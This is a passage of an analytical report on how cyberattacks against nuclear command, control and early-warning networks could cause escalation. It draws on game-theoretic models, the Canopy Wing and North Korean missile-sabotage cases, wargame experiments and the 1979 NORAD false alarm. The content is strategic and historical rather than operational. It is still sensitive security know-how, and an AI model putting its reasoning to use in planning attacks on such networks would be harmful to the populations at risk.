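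The escalation could stop at several points. American engineers might restore the data from a backup. The president can wait, because China can't easily find American submarines. Chinese leaders still have missiles elsewhere. The most likely result is probably a more destructive conventional war. But neither government could easily reassure the other, because China would have to admit what its hackers had done and explain which part was a mistake.

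### What governments say they would do

In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Trump administration warned that it might use nuclear weapons in response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal*, include attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, "their command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities". According to the Arms Control Association, the Obama administration's 2010 review also reserved nuclear use for "extreme circumstances" but did not include these examples. The 2018 review does not define exactly what makes an attack "significant".

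Officials presented the warning as a way to prevent such attacks. Patrick Shanahan, then the deputy defense secretary, called the change "stabilizing", according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). In 2020 Christopher Ford, a State Department official, said potential enemies had to understand the policy with "crystalline clarity", because China was exploring ways to attack satellites in the orbits that American nuclear command uses (The Diplomat's *Space-Based Nuclear Command and Control and the ‘Non-Nuclear Strategic Attack’*).

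Acton considers the threat disproportionate and thinks rivals may dismiss it as bluster. If they did, they might attack anyway, and a president would then have to carry out the threat or abandon it.

The Biden administration's 2022 review replaced the 2018 list with a vaguer statement that nuclear weapons also helped deter a narrow range of other high-consequence attacks. *Pentagon Drafting New Nuclear Strategy To Expand Options for Tactical Nuclear Weapons* (DeCamp, 2026) cites an NBC News report that the strategy now being drafted would emphasize tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited use. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wrote in testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) that the department was increasing the president's nuclear options. Having more options for limited nuclear use could make the threat of a nuclear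 response to an attack on warning systems more credible, but it could also give Russian and Chinese leaders more reason to see an attack on their own sensors as the prelude to a limited nuclear strike.

Russia has a comparable policy. Its published nuclear doctrine, issued in 2020 and revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use if an enemy acts against critical state or military sites and this would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The wording isn't limited to nuclear or physical attacks, so a serious enough cyberattack could qualify, though the loss of a single radar probably would not.

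China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A few Chinese analysts have suggested that conventional attacks meant to neutralize China's nuclear forces might be an ambiguous case under that pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Risks and Realities of China's Nuclear Forces*.

### Commercial satellites

Acton complained in 2018 that the Pentagon showed little interest in reducing its dependence on a few highly capable shared satellites. The move to more, cheaper satellites, many of them commercial, should ease part of this problem, because losing one is less likely to look like an attempt to blind the United States.

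Commercial satellites make it harder to keep nuclear command out of a conventional war. The hypothetical plan in *Phase One Blinding the Eagle* targets the Starlink and Iridium networks because armed forces use them as backup communications. If either network also carried warning data or messages for nuclear forces, an attacker might not know it. NSI's *Outer Space Earthly Escalation* warns that conventional fighting in space already threatens nuclear missions, and that commercial and military systems are becoming more entangled.

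Having many satellites protects less well against cyberattacks than against missiles, because satellites that run the same software or depend on the same control center could fail together. It is also unclear how declared nuclear threats would apply to satellites owned by a company whose customers may include airlines and shipping companies as well as several armies.

### Whether sharing deters attack

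Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, argue that analysts have exaggerated the danger. A leader whose nuclear forces are under threat can negotiate, surrender, fight on with conventional weapons, or move missiles and submarines out of reach. Using nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate would usually be worse than any of these options.

Nuclear-capable aircraft have fought in several wars without provoking nuclear use. American B-29 and B-45 bombers flew conventional missions in Korea and met Soviet fighters there. India used nuclear-capable Mirage jets against Pakistani forces in 1999. An enemy would also probably have too little time to identify such an aircraft, reach a leader and launch a missile, because a bomber flying at 1,000 kilometers an hour covers the last 100 kilometers in six minutes.

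These examples are better evidence about shared weapons than about shared networks. Damage to a warning or communications network can last for days, long enough for leaders to become afraid and act. Kroenig and Massa cite the destruction of Iraq's command network in 1991, after which Saddam Hussein did not use chemical weapons, but they acknowledge that there was no comparable case involving a nuclear-armed state. A partly comparable case followed in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Russia had other radars, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to exploit the gap.

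Kroenig and Massa think sharing systems might even make nuclear war less likely. When nuclear and conventional missiles are mixed, an attacker has to destroy more targets to escape retaliation. An attacker who fears nuclear escalation may also leave shared systems alone. China may have mixed its missiles partly for this reason, although some scholars doubt that the mixing was deliberate. Acton and colleagues think China may resist separating the two forces because separation could make attacks on the conventional ones harder to deter.

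For this to work, an attacker has to know that a system is shared. An attacker would know this about the DF-26, whose two roles are public knowledge, and about American warning satellites, but often not about a data link or processing center. Governments keep the layout of nuclear networks secret, and revealing which conventional systems support them would also show an enemy where to strike.

For the risk of escalation to protect shared systems, the attacker must also take it seriously, and there is less evidence of that. China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan attacks on shared systems in a conventional war. Acton and colleagues report that officials and experts in China and Russia generally don't regard inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. Kroenig and Massa advise the United States to keep such systems on its target lists and to tell rivals to expect attacks on them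 in a major war. If other planners are as unworried about escalation, the risk of it will not deter them from attacking these systems.

A government might hesitate to bomb a radar that it knows has a nuclear role, but it is less likely to hesitate over a cyberattack that it expects to be temporary and hard to trace. If malware aimed at a conventional network accidentally spreads into a nuclear one, deterrence can't prevent it, because nobody decided to attack the nuclear network.

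## Secret cyber weapons, failed bargains and use-or-lose pressure

A government that has secretly broken into a rival's nuclear command network gains a military advantage, but it can't easily use it as a threat. If it tells the rival about the break-in, the rival will look for the vulnerability and fix it. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, call this the cyber commitment problem. They argue that it could lead two governments into a war that both would have avoided if they had known the same facts.

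The political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about a government that never notices an attack on its command network than about one that notices and panics. Most analysts had worried about panic. A government that doesn't notice the attack will keep making threats that it can no longer carry out. If it found the intruder, it would at least learn that it is weaker than it thought, and it might back down.

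### Weapons to show and weapons to hide

Nuclear threats work because governments can show the weapons behind them. Most weapons become less useful once an enemy has studied them, but an ICBM loses little, because defenses are unreliable and a single missile that gets through could destroy a capital. The Soviet Union was secretive about almost everything else, yet it drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign attachés and let American satellites photograph its bases. Both superpowers could therefore roughly estimate how much damage they would suffer in a war.

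An exploit usually works only while the target doesn't know about it. Gartzke and Lindsay note that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that within weeks of its discovery engineers had patched the flaws it used. An attacker could make a vague threat, such as "we can switch off your missiles", but a government with no such ability could say the same thing. A threat detailed enough to be convincing would probably also let the target's engineers find the flaw.

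Conventional forces can have a milder form of this problem. Japan could not warn the United States that it was able to attack Pearl Harbor, because the Americans would have dispersed their fleet and the attack would no longer have worked.

A government with a reputation for skilled hacking may still deter some rivals without revealing any particular exploit. An implant in hard-to-reach hardware might also take longer to remove than a crisis lasts, so the government that planted it could reveal it and demand concessions. But the rival could break the deal after repairing its network.

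Secrecy can also mislead allies. A country may take risks that it would avoid if it knew its nuclear protector's command network was compromised. If the protector instead has secret access to an adversary's network, its allies may not understand why it is so confident, and its actions may look reckless to them.

### A bargain that disappears

In a hypothetical example, countries A and B both claim something worth 1, which they could divide. If they fight, each has a 50 percent chance of winning all of it, and each loses 0.3 from the fighting, win or lose. Each can expect 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 from a war, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. Both are therefore better off with any deal that gives B between 0.2 and 0.8, leaving the rest to A.

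B then secretly gets into A's command network. B's chance of winning rises to 90 percent and its losses from fighting fall to 0.05, because many of A's forces would never receive their orders. War is now worth 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 to B. A doesn't know this, so it still offers at most 0.8.

| Situation | Least B accepts | Most A offers | Possible deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No exploit | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
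| B has a secret exploit | 0.85 | 0.8 | None |
| A knows about the exploit but can't remove it | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 to 1 |
| A knows about the exploit and removes it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

If A knew about the exploit and couldn't remove it, A would expect 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 from a war and would rather give up everything than fight. A deal would then be possible. But B can't be sure that A would be unable to remove the exploit, and if A did remove it, B would lose the advantage it gave. B therefore keeps the exploit secret, and A won't offer enough to satisfy B.

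A could suspect that B has an exploit, reason correctly and still run a high risk of war. If A thought there was a 12.5 percent chance of an exploit, its expected value from war would fall to 0.15, so in principle it would be willing to offer B 0.85. But A would have good reason to offer less. Suppose A can make only one offer. An offer of just over 0.2 avoids war only if B has no exploit, while an offer of 0.85 avoids war either way but leaves A with only 0.15. On average, the low offer is better for A unless it thinks the chance of an exploit is above 65 percent.

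Gartzke and Lindsay expect nuclear powers to realize gradually that intruders may have compromised their networks, but to keep underestimating how vulnerable they are. In his later list of 21 routes to nuclear escalation, Lindsay calls the commitment problem the most dangerous. It is the only one he rates as fully rational, so clear thinking in a crisis would not remove it. He concedes that its plausibility is debatable, because disarming a nuclear power through a cyber operation would be so hard.

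### Evenly and unevenly matched rivals

Gartzke and Lindsay work out what would happen in a crisis depending on whether an attacker has compromised the target's network, whether the target detects the compromise and whether it can repair the damage.

| What the target finds | No real compromise | Real compromise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | War |
| An intrusion it can't remove | The rival can bluff, or the target feels use-or-lose pressure | The rival can coerce, or the target feels use-or-lose pressure |
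| An intrusion it removes | Growing mistrust | Growing mistrust |

A detection error or false evidence planted by a rival can lead a target to believe there is an intrusion when there isn't one. Removing a real intrusion restores the balance of power, but the target has learned that its rival was willing to interfere with its nuclear forces.

Gartzke and Lindsay then consider where different pairs of states are likely to fall in the table. Two strong cyber powers, such as the United States and Russia, are the most likely to stay in the stable part, because each defends its networks well enough that an undetected compromise would be difficult. Deterrence is slightly less secure between India and Pakistan. Each has network weaknesses that might tempt the other, but both may lack the skill to exploit them. They add that a crisis between these two would be dangerous for other reasons, such as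 the short time for decisions.

The most dangerous pairs are rivals of unequal strength, such as the United States and North Korea, or Israel and Iran, although Iran has no nuclear weapons. The stronger state has a good reason to prepare a cyberattack on a small arsenal, because the attack might stop most or all of the missiles if deterrence fails. But these preparations also make nuclear war more likely, because the weaker state may not detect them and may be willing to take a crisis to the brink of war in the belief that its weapons still work.

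The United States and China fall in between. China has a reasonable chance of detecting an American intrusion, so Gartzke and Lindsay think coercion, use-or-lose pressure or growing mistrust is more likely than a war that takes China by surprise. China may also enter American networks to spy. The Americans would probably detect and remove the intruder, but they could not be sure that it had only been spying.

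Gartzke and Lindsay based these judgments on general reasoning about each side's skills. They did not study the pairs in detail, and secrecy would have made that difficult. They were also writing when North Korea had perhaps a dozen bombs and no reliable way to deliver them. It has since tested missiles with the range to hit American cities, so the United States would now risk far more by relying on an exploit that might fail.

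Soper (2019), in *A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game*, reaches a somewhat different result with a formal model. It adapts Chicken, a game in which two players head for a collision, each hoping the other will give way, and the worst outcome occurs if neither does. In Soper's version, the players can attack each other's nuclear command networks before the confrontation. When both have advanced cyber capabilities, conflict becomes more likely whether or not they know each other's strength. When only one has them and both know it, the stronger player stands firm and the situation is more stable. When the players are unsure of each other's capabilities, a one-sided advantage can be stabilizing or destabilizing, depending on their prior beliefs.

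A simpler version of Chicken shows how capabilities on both sides can raise the danger. Suppose a player gains 1 if only the other gives way, loses 1 if only it gives way, and loses 10 if neither does and they collide. If both give way, neither gains or loses. In the equilibrium where neither can predict the other, each stands firm 10 percent of the time, so they collide 1 percent of the time. If cyberattacks cut each player's loss in a collision from 10 to 5, each stands firm 20 percent of the time, and collisions become four times as likely, at 4 percent.

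Soper's result about two strong players seems to contradict Gartzke and Lindsay, who consider two strong cyber powers the safest pair. The main reason is probably that Gartzke and Lindsay assume states that are good at attacking are also good at stopping attacks, so most attacks between them would fail. If AI improved attacks much faster than governments could repair their networks, Soper's result would become the better guide. The two accounts differ less on uneven pairs, since Gartzke and Lindsay predict war only when the weaker side doesn't know about its disadvantage.

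### Canopy Wing

The United States seems to have had a secret capability of this kind during the Cold War. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a program called Canopy Wing in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents about it, allegedly from a source in NATO. The documents described blocking communications just before an attack so that the Soviets could not retaliate, destroying command bunkers with precision weapons, and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines.

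Canopy Wing relied on electronic warfare and physical attacks, though Gartzke and Lindsay think cyber operations could now achieve many of the same effects. They doubt that anyone seriously planned to use it without also striking the Soviet nuclear forces. The Soviets would have recovered from a temporary blackout and expected an attack to follow. Their repairs would also have outdated much of the American intelligence about their network, so the United States could have used Canopy Wing only once. An attacker can therefore feel use-or-lose pressure too, especially once a war has begun and the enemy's network starts to change.

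According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), the Americans kept the program secret because it would have been very valuable in a war, but the Soviets could apparently fix the weaknesses fairly easily if they learned of them. *Digital Strangelove* (Lindsay, 2020) says the Soviets did learn of the program from their spy and changed their communications protocols. Green and Long say only that the Soviets may have fixed the weaknesses in their strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

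The discovery came when Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack. Between 1981 and 1989, the Soviet and East German intelligence services worked together on Project RYaN, a system for detecting signs that the West was about to strike first. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe it as part of the Soviet response to a feared "decapitation" strike by NATO's nuclear forces. Documents about a program for silencing Soviet commanders must have seemed to confirm the threat. Lindsay quotes Warsaw Pact officials who said that Canopy Wing "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines".

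As far as anyone has disclosed, the Soviets responded with repairs and didn't move towards nuclear use. But they had time for repairs, which they might not have had in a crisis. Most of what outsiders know about Canopy Wing comes from the other side's spies, so it is uncertain how much of the program would have worked.

### Disrupting missiles before launch

A more recent American effort targeted the missiles. The Pentagon calls such operations "left of launch" because they take place before or just as a missile lifts off. The Irish Times' *America's secret 'cyberwar' against North Korean missiles*, a reprint of a 2017 New York Times investigation, reports that President Barack Obama ordered officials in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic strikes on North Korea's missile program. The interceptors meant to protect the United States had failed in 56 percent of their flight tests, even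 under nearly ideal conditions. President George W. Bush had earlier accelerated efforts to plant defective parts in North Korea's supply chain.

Many North Korean missiles then exploded, broke up or veered off course. The Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, had an overall failure rate of 88 percent. Supporters of the program thought it had delayed North Korea's ICBMs by several years. Skeptics pointed to manufacturing errors, disgruntled insiders and incompetence. North Korea was also trying new designs and engines, which often fail in early tests. It is impossible to tell from the failure rate alone whether sabotage or bad engineering was responsible. North Korea also launched three medium-range missiles successfully in the eight months before the report.

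The United States disclosed part of the effort in 2013, when General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced a policy of using cyber and electronic attacks against missiles. He did not mention North Korea, but a map in the policy paper showed one of its missiles heading for the United States. Officials kept the methods secret, and the newspaper agreed to withhold details that might help North Korea defeat them. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, reportedly ordered an investigation into whether the Americans were sabotaging his launches.

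The case shows how a government can advertise a general capability without revealing a particular exploit. But the advertising didn't stop the missile program. Lindsay suggests that discovering sabotage can even encourage a country to continue, because it shows that the saboteur fears the weapon but is reluctant to bomb it. A country can also recover more easily from a disrupted test than from a disrupted wartime launch. Obama observed that North Korea learned from every test, including failures.

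Lewis and Unal (2019), in *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems*, argue that it hardly matters whether the operations worked or were mainly a bluff. If North Korea believes its missiles might fail when it needs them, it may decide in a conflict that it has to use them before it loses them. But doubt about its missiles could also make North Korea more cautious, since a failed nuclear launch would invite retaliation without harming the enemy. The result depends on what its leaders expect to happen if they wait.

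### When the target might strike first

Suppose that country A would lose F in a nuclear war that it started and S in one that began with an attack on it. If it waits and no attack comes, it loses nothing. With a probability p of being attacked, A's expected loss is p × S if it waits and F if it strikes first. Striking first therefore reduces A's expected loss only if p is greater than F/S.

When both sides can be sure of retaliating, starting a war is almost as bad as being attacked. If F is 90 and S is 100, the threshold is 0.9, and A should wait unless it is more than 90 percent sure that an attack is coming. If the enemy's command network is vulnerable, A could block part of the retaliation by striking first. If that lowers F to 60, the threshold falls to 0.6.

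A's own vulnerability can have the same effect. If an attack would also cut A off from its surviving forces, A could not retaliate or bargain for an end to the war, and S might rise to 150. With F still at 90, the threshold is again 0.6. The enemy also has more to gain from attacking a state that might be unable to respond, so p may rise while the threshold falls. If each side knows the other is under this pressure, each has more reason to fear an attack and to consider striking first.

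The difference between a threshold of 0.6 and one of 0.9 could matter a great deal in a crisis. In the example of the communications center, finding an intruder raised to 67 percent the probability that the rival was preparing to attack the network. The probability of a nuclear attack was much lower, but a leader who confused the two would cross the 0.6 threshold and stay well below the 0.9 threshold.

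Secure submarines are the best way to keep the threshold high. In a first strike, A can't destroy enemy submarines it can't find, so F stays close to S. A's own submarines make an attack on A less attractive and keep S from rising, because A could still retaliate. But hidden submarines will reassure a leader less if that leader believes an intruder could block every channel for sending them orders.

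The calculation leaves out what A could lose by waiting when it is already doing badly. If A is losing a conventional war, it might expect to lose 20 even if no nuclear attack comes. The threshold is then (F − 20)/(S − 20), which for F = 60 and S = 100 is 0.5 instead of 0.6. A government in that position might also use a few nuclear weapons to frighten the enemy into stopping, an option on Lindsay's list.

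A paper from IDA, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, argues that the United States could openly assume that intruders will compromise its nuclear command systems and still have a credible, if imperfect, deterrent. An enemy would need to be confident of stopping almost every weapon, because the defender needs only a few to get through. Leaders who understood this would have less reason to panic if they discovered an intruder.

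### Responses that look safer

A government that doubts its command network may turn to predelegation or launch on warning to make sure it can still retaliate. Cyber intrusions can increase the risk of accidents under either policy.

President Dwight Eisenhower predelegated nuclear authority to some American commanders in the late 1950s. Such authority would naturally apply when commanders lose contact with the leader, which an intruder or a faulty part can cause. The circuit card failure that cut off 50 American missiles in 2010 would have been far more dangerous if the crews had had standing permission to fire when they lost contact with their superiors.

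The risk also grows with the number of people who have launch authority. If ten commanders each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of wrongly deciding that the conditions for launch have been met, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 1 in 1,000 per year, or roughly 4 percent over 40 years. A government that grants the authority only during a crisis shortens the period of risk but relies on commanders' judgment when they are most likely to be frightened and badly informed.

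Launch on warning does little for a government that mainly worries about its computers being hacked. Within minutes, the leader has to trust completely the warning data and communications network that an intruder may have reached. Riding out an attack before retaliating at least prevents a launch based on a false warning.

The Soviet Union's solution was Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985. In the usual account, leaders would activate it when they feared an attack. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a deep bunker would gain the authority to retaliate. The crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting firing orders to the surviving forces. Accounts differ on whether Perimeter could ever act without the crew. In 2011 the commander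 of Russia's missile forces said it was still in service.

Perimeter could make a crisis safer by allowing a leader who receives an unclear warning to wait, knowing that others will retaliate if the attack is real. But an intruder might be able to cause the loss of contact, and corrupted data could make an earthquake or an industrial accident look like a nuclear explosion. The crew would then be the last safeguard, with almost no way to find out what had happened above ground, and a version of the system that worked without a crew would lack even that safeguard.

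The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter American planners who had never heard of it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter an attack for the same reason.

### Would a leader stake a city on an untested exploit?

One objection to Gartzke and Lindsay is that no sane leader would start a nuclear war because of an exploit that nobody could fully test. The bargaining example supports this objection once it includes the chance that the exploit fails. Suppose B's exploit works with probability q and, if it fails, B is left fighting the ordinary war, which is worth 0.2 to B. B then prefers war to A's best offer of 0.8 only if q is above 92 percent.

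That still understates the harm if the exploit fails. A might then destroy one of B's cities, which B would surely value far more than the disputed territory. If B values the city ten times as much, war is worthwhile for B only if the exploit is at least 99.5 percent reliable. Engineers could hardly promise that reliability for an attack on a secret network that they had never been able to test under wartime conditions. If the leader understands these odds, a secret exploit won't make a deliberate nuclear war attractive.

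A leader may not understand the secret cyber weapons available. Lindsay lists overconfidence in an attack on the enemy's command system as a separate route to escalation. Secrecy makes this mistake more likely, because only a few people are allowed to know how the exploit works and what could go wrong. Green and Long report that some American war games include secret capabilities as what one participant called "magic pixie dust". The players learn nothing about the capability and have to trust that it will work. A president's advisers could be in much the same position.

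An exploit can also make a crisis more dangerous without persuading anyone to start a war. A government that thinks its exploit could limit the damage from a war may hold out a little longer, expecting the other side to give way. The other side believes its deterrent is intact, so it holds out too. In the game of Chicken, a collision becomes more likely when both players have less to fear from it, even though neither wants it.

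Even an unreliable exploit becomes more attractive when a leader thinks nuclear war is coming anyway. If an exploit has a 50 percent chance of reducing F from 90 to 60, the average loss from striking first is 75, and the threshold for doing so falls from 0.9 to 0.75. A leader who would never use the exploit to win territory might use it if 80 percent sure that the enemy was about to attack.

Given this objection, a calculated war over limited stakes is very unlikely, but the objection is much weaker late in a crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay write that attacks on nuclear command raise a "still miniscule risk slightly more".

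### If exploits were easy to replace

The commitment problem depends on exploits being scarce. If AI could find a new exploit soon after the target had patched the last vulnerability, a government could reveal one exploit to prove its ability and keep others in reserve. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, find that states are more likely to reveal secret capabilities if they can duplicate them and if the rival's ability to respond with countermeasures is doubtful. AI could help meet the first condition.

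After the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air-defense communications. The disclosure was less risky because the United States had other ways to listen and the Soviets were likely to be slow to change their procedures. In the 1960s, the United States hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to regain part of that ability. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, identifies three situations in which states may reveal secret capabilities during a crisis: as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risk in a brinkmanship contest, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

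An exploit against a nuclear command network is probably closer to the submarine case, even with AI. Besides a software flaw, an attacker needs access and inside knowledge, which AI can't quickly replace. Revealing one exploit would also prompt the target to search its whole network using its own AI.

How much the attacker would lose from this search depends on how independent the remaining exploits are. If three are left and each has an independent 50 percent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is seven in eight. But if all three rely on the same infected maintenance laptop, the target can remove them all by replacing the laptop. The target also can't check a claim that more exploits exist, so the attacker might have to use several of them to prove the claim.

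Secrecy would matter less if the target repaired its network slowly, because the attacker could reveal an exploit and still threaten to use it for months. Revealing it would ease the bargaining problem, since both sides would know who was stronger. In the example, A would agree to give B at least 0.85.

It would also leave A with a nuclear command network that a hostile rival had just shown to be compromised, and months to wait for the repair. In Gartzke and Lindsay's table, a target that has detected an intrusion it can't remove may accept the rival's demands or feel pressure to use its weapons while it still can. Easily replaced exploits would therefore make a war that takes the target by surprise less likely, but could make a war that the target starts out of fear more likely. An attacker would also find it harder to reassure the target after a deal, because it could promise to give up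 the exploit it had revealed but not its ability to find another.

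## How leaders react: wargames and false alarms

Theory can show when a leader would gain from using a secret exploit, but not whether a real leader would try it. There is no public case to study, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from wargames, in which researchers record the choices people make in imaginary crises, and from false alarms, in which officers had to judge warnings of attacks that weren't happening.

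### A crisis between two invented countries

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran the same wargame with 580 players in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020. They held sessions at American military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory, in Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and online. About 71 percent of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. One of the online players was a former head of state. Roughly one in six players had nuclear expertise, and a similar share were cyber specialists.

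Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of Our State, a nuclear-armed country. In the milder of two crises, an equally strong neighbor, Other State, stirs up an uprising in a border region, announces that it now rules the region, and threatens to use any means to keep it, including nuclear weapons. In the severe crisis, Other State invades, mobilizes its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Teams chose from a list of 16 actions, ranging from diplomacy to nuclear attack, and wrote a plan. Each player then answered a survey about their reasons.

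The researchers varied only what each team knew about the two nuclear command networks. A team could have an exploit against Other State's network, a vulnerability in its own, both or neither. Teams with the exploit were told in a handout that it had a high probability of success and would cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The handout on the vulnerability described an exploit held by Other State in nearly the same words, and added that it was unclear how to fix the weakness.

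A real exploit would probably be much less powerful. The researchers chose an extreme case because earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change behavior. If even this exploit had made no difference, they could have concluded that weaker ones wouldn't either.

### Bold with an exploit, cautious with a weakness

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. In the severe one 9 percent did, and all of them had an exploit.

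| What the team had | Nuclear alert, milder crisis | Used its exploit, milder crisis | Used its exploit, severe crisis | Used nuclear weapons, severe crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | – | – | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | – | – | 0% |

The teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to put their nuclear forces on alert in the severe crisis. They should have been the most dangerous if fear of losing control drove leaders to strike first. Many of their players (60 percent in the milder crisis and 48 percent in the severe one) said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work. No team cited fear for its own network as a reason for nuclear use in its written plan.

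Teams with an exploit were more ambitious. In the severe crisis, 43 teams planned counterforce attacks. Twenty relied on a cyberattack against nuclear command, and another 19 combined one with other attacks, such as air strikes on the weapons. Only four planned no cyberattack. One team intended to disable Other State's command network, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional forces, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

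Many players chose the exploit because they thought it was less escalatory than bombing. They reasoned that it was covert and that Other State might not know who was responsible. A government that had just lost contact with its nuclear forces during a war might not agree.

The researchers concluded that a team's overconfidence in its exploit was more dangerous than fear of its own vulnerability. Some of that confidence came from the handout, according to which the exploit would probably work. The teams without an exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. Slightly more than 30 percent of them included one in their plans for the severe crisis anyway, and many of those built the whole plan around it. Many teams with a vulnerability also planned to patch or otherwise deal with it, although according to the handout nobody knew how.

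In the milder crisis, fear did make teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability much more reluctant to use the exploit than teams with only an exploit. In the severe crisis, that reluctance disappeared. One team reasoned that its own network must already be compromised, so it should attack Other State's network to gain time. Mutual vulnerability may therefore discourage cyberattacks on nuclear command early in a crisis, but not once fighting has begun.

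About 95 teams played the severe crisis, and 9 percent of them, or eight or nine teams, used nuclear weapons. If half of the teams had an exploit and it made no difference, the chance that all of the teams using nuclear weapons would come from that half is below 1 percent. The link between exploits and nuclear use is therefore unlikely to be luck. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is much less certain because it amounts to two or three teams.

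The game also had no live opponent. Teams never saw their exploit fail or Other State retaliate, so the results show how people might begin a counterforce campaign but not whether they would continue it after something went wrong.

### Giving launch authority to officers or machines

Some teams responded to a vulnerability by predelegating nuclear launch authority or automating launches. There is no percentage for either choice because neither was on the list of 16 actions. They were recorded only when a team thought of them and wrote them down.

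In the milder crisis, one team authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell Other State it had done so. Another team planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own authority if Other State used nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war. Others wanted "dead hand" orders or an autonomous system.

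These teams hoped to convince Other State that hacking their network would not stop retaliation. But a commander under orders to respond to a successful network attack would have to distinguish an attack from a malfunction.

However, announcing an automated launch system might work as a threat. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its troops. Some read that President Vladimir Putin would make the final decision to launch, and others that an AI system would launch automatically.

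In a first experiment with 800 members of the public, automation added about 12 percentage points to the average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out the threat. The share strongly opposed to crossing Russia's red line rose from 11 to 20 percent. Two later experiments used milder wording, one with about 1,060 members of the public and the other with 117 members of Parliament. All three experiments gave some support to the idea that automation makes a threat more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent.

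The respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, but in a real crisis a rival might think the announcement was a bluff. The experiments still suggest that a government could see an advantage in automation. The public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the members of Parliament did not.

### Whether people react to a cyberattack as they would to a bomb

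A leader's response to a cyberattack may also depend on what the public will support. In 2019 Sarah Kreps and Schneider published survey experiments comparing Americans' reactions to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when its effects were similar to those of a conventional attack. One explanation Schneider offers in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* is that cyber operations may not provoke the same emotions as more visible uses of power.

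Respondents also showed restraint in an experiment described in The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018). About 52 percent of the 800 chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred to escalate with offensive cyber operations. In related games, players representing Chinese leaders tended to wait and gather intelligence.

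But people who regard cyberattacks as mild may also be quicker to approve them. Lauren Sukin, a political scientist at Oxford, asked Americans about military strikes while randomly varying the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. Expected deaths mattered most, but respondents preferred cyberattacks to every other weapon even when the other features were the same. The wargame players showed a similar preference when they chose an attack on nuclear command as the less escalatory option.

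Surveys are a weaker guide than long wargames to how leaders would act in a nuclear crisis. When Schneider's team gave the same scenario to survey respondents, 73 percent correctly answered questions about its content, compared with 97.5 percent of players in an online version of the game. Players also had to persuade each other, and one who played a head of government recalled being "overruled and impeached" for wanting to use nuclear weapons.

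### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles launched from submarines. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and ICBMs. The warning came from a simulated attack meant for testing. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that test software had somehow fed the regular display, although press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. It also reports that NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

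In an account attached to William Odom's White House memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter why officers did not believe the warning. Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

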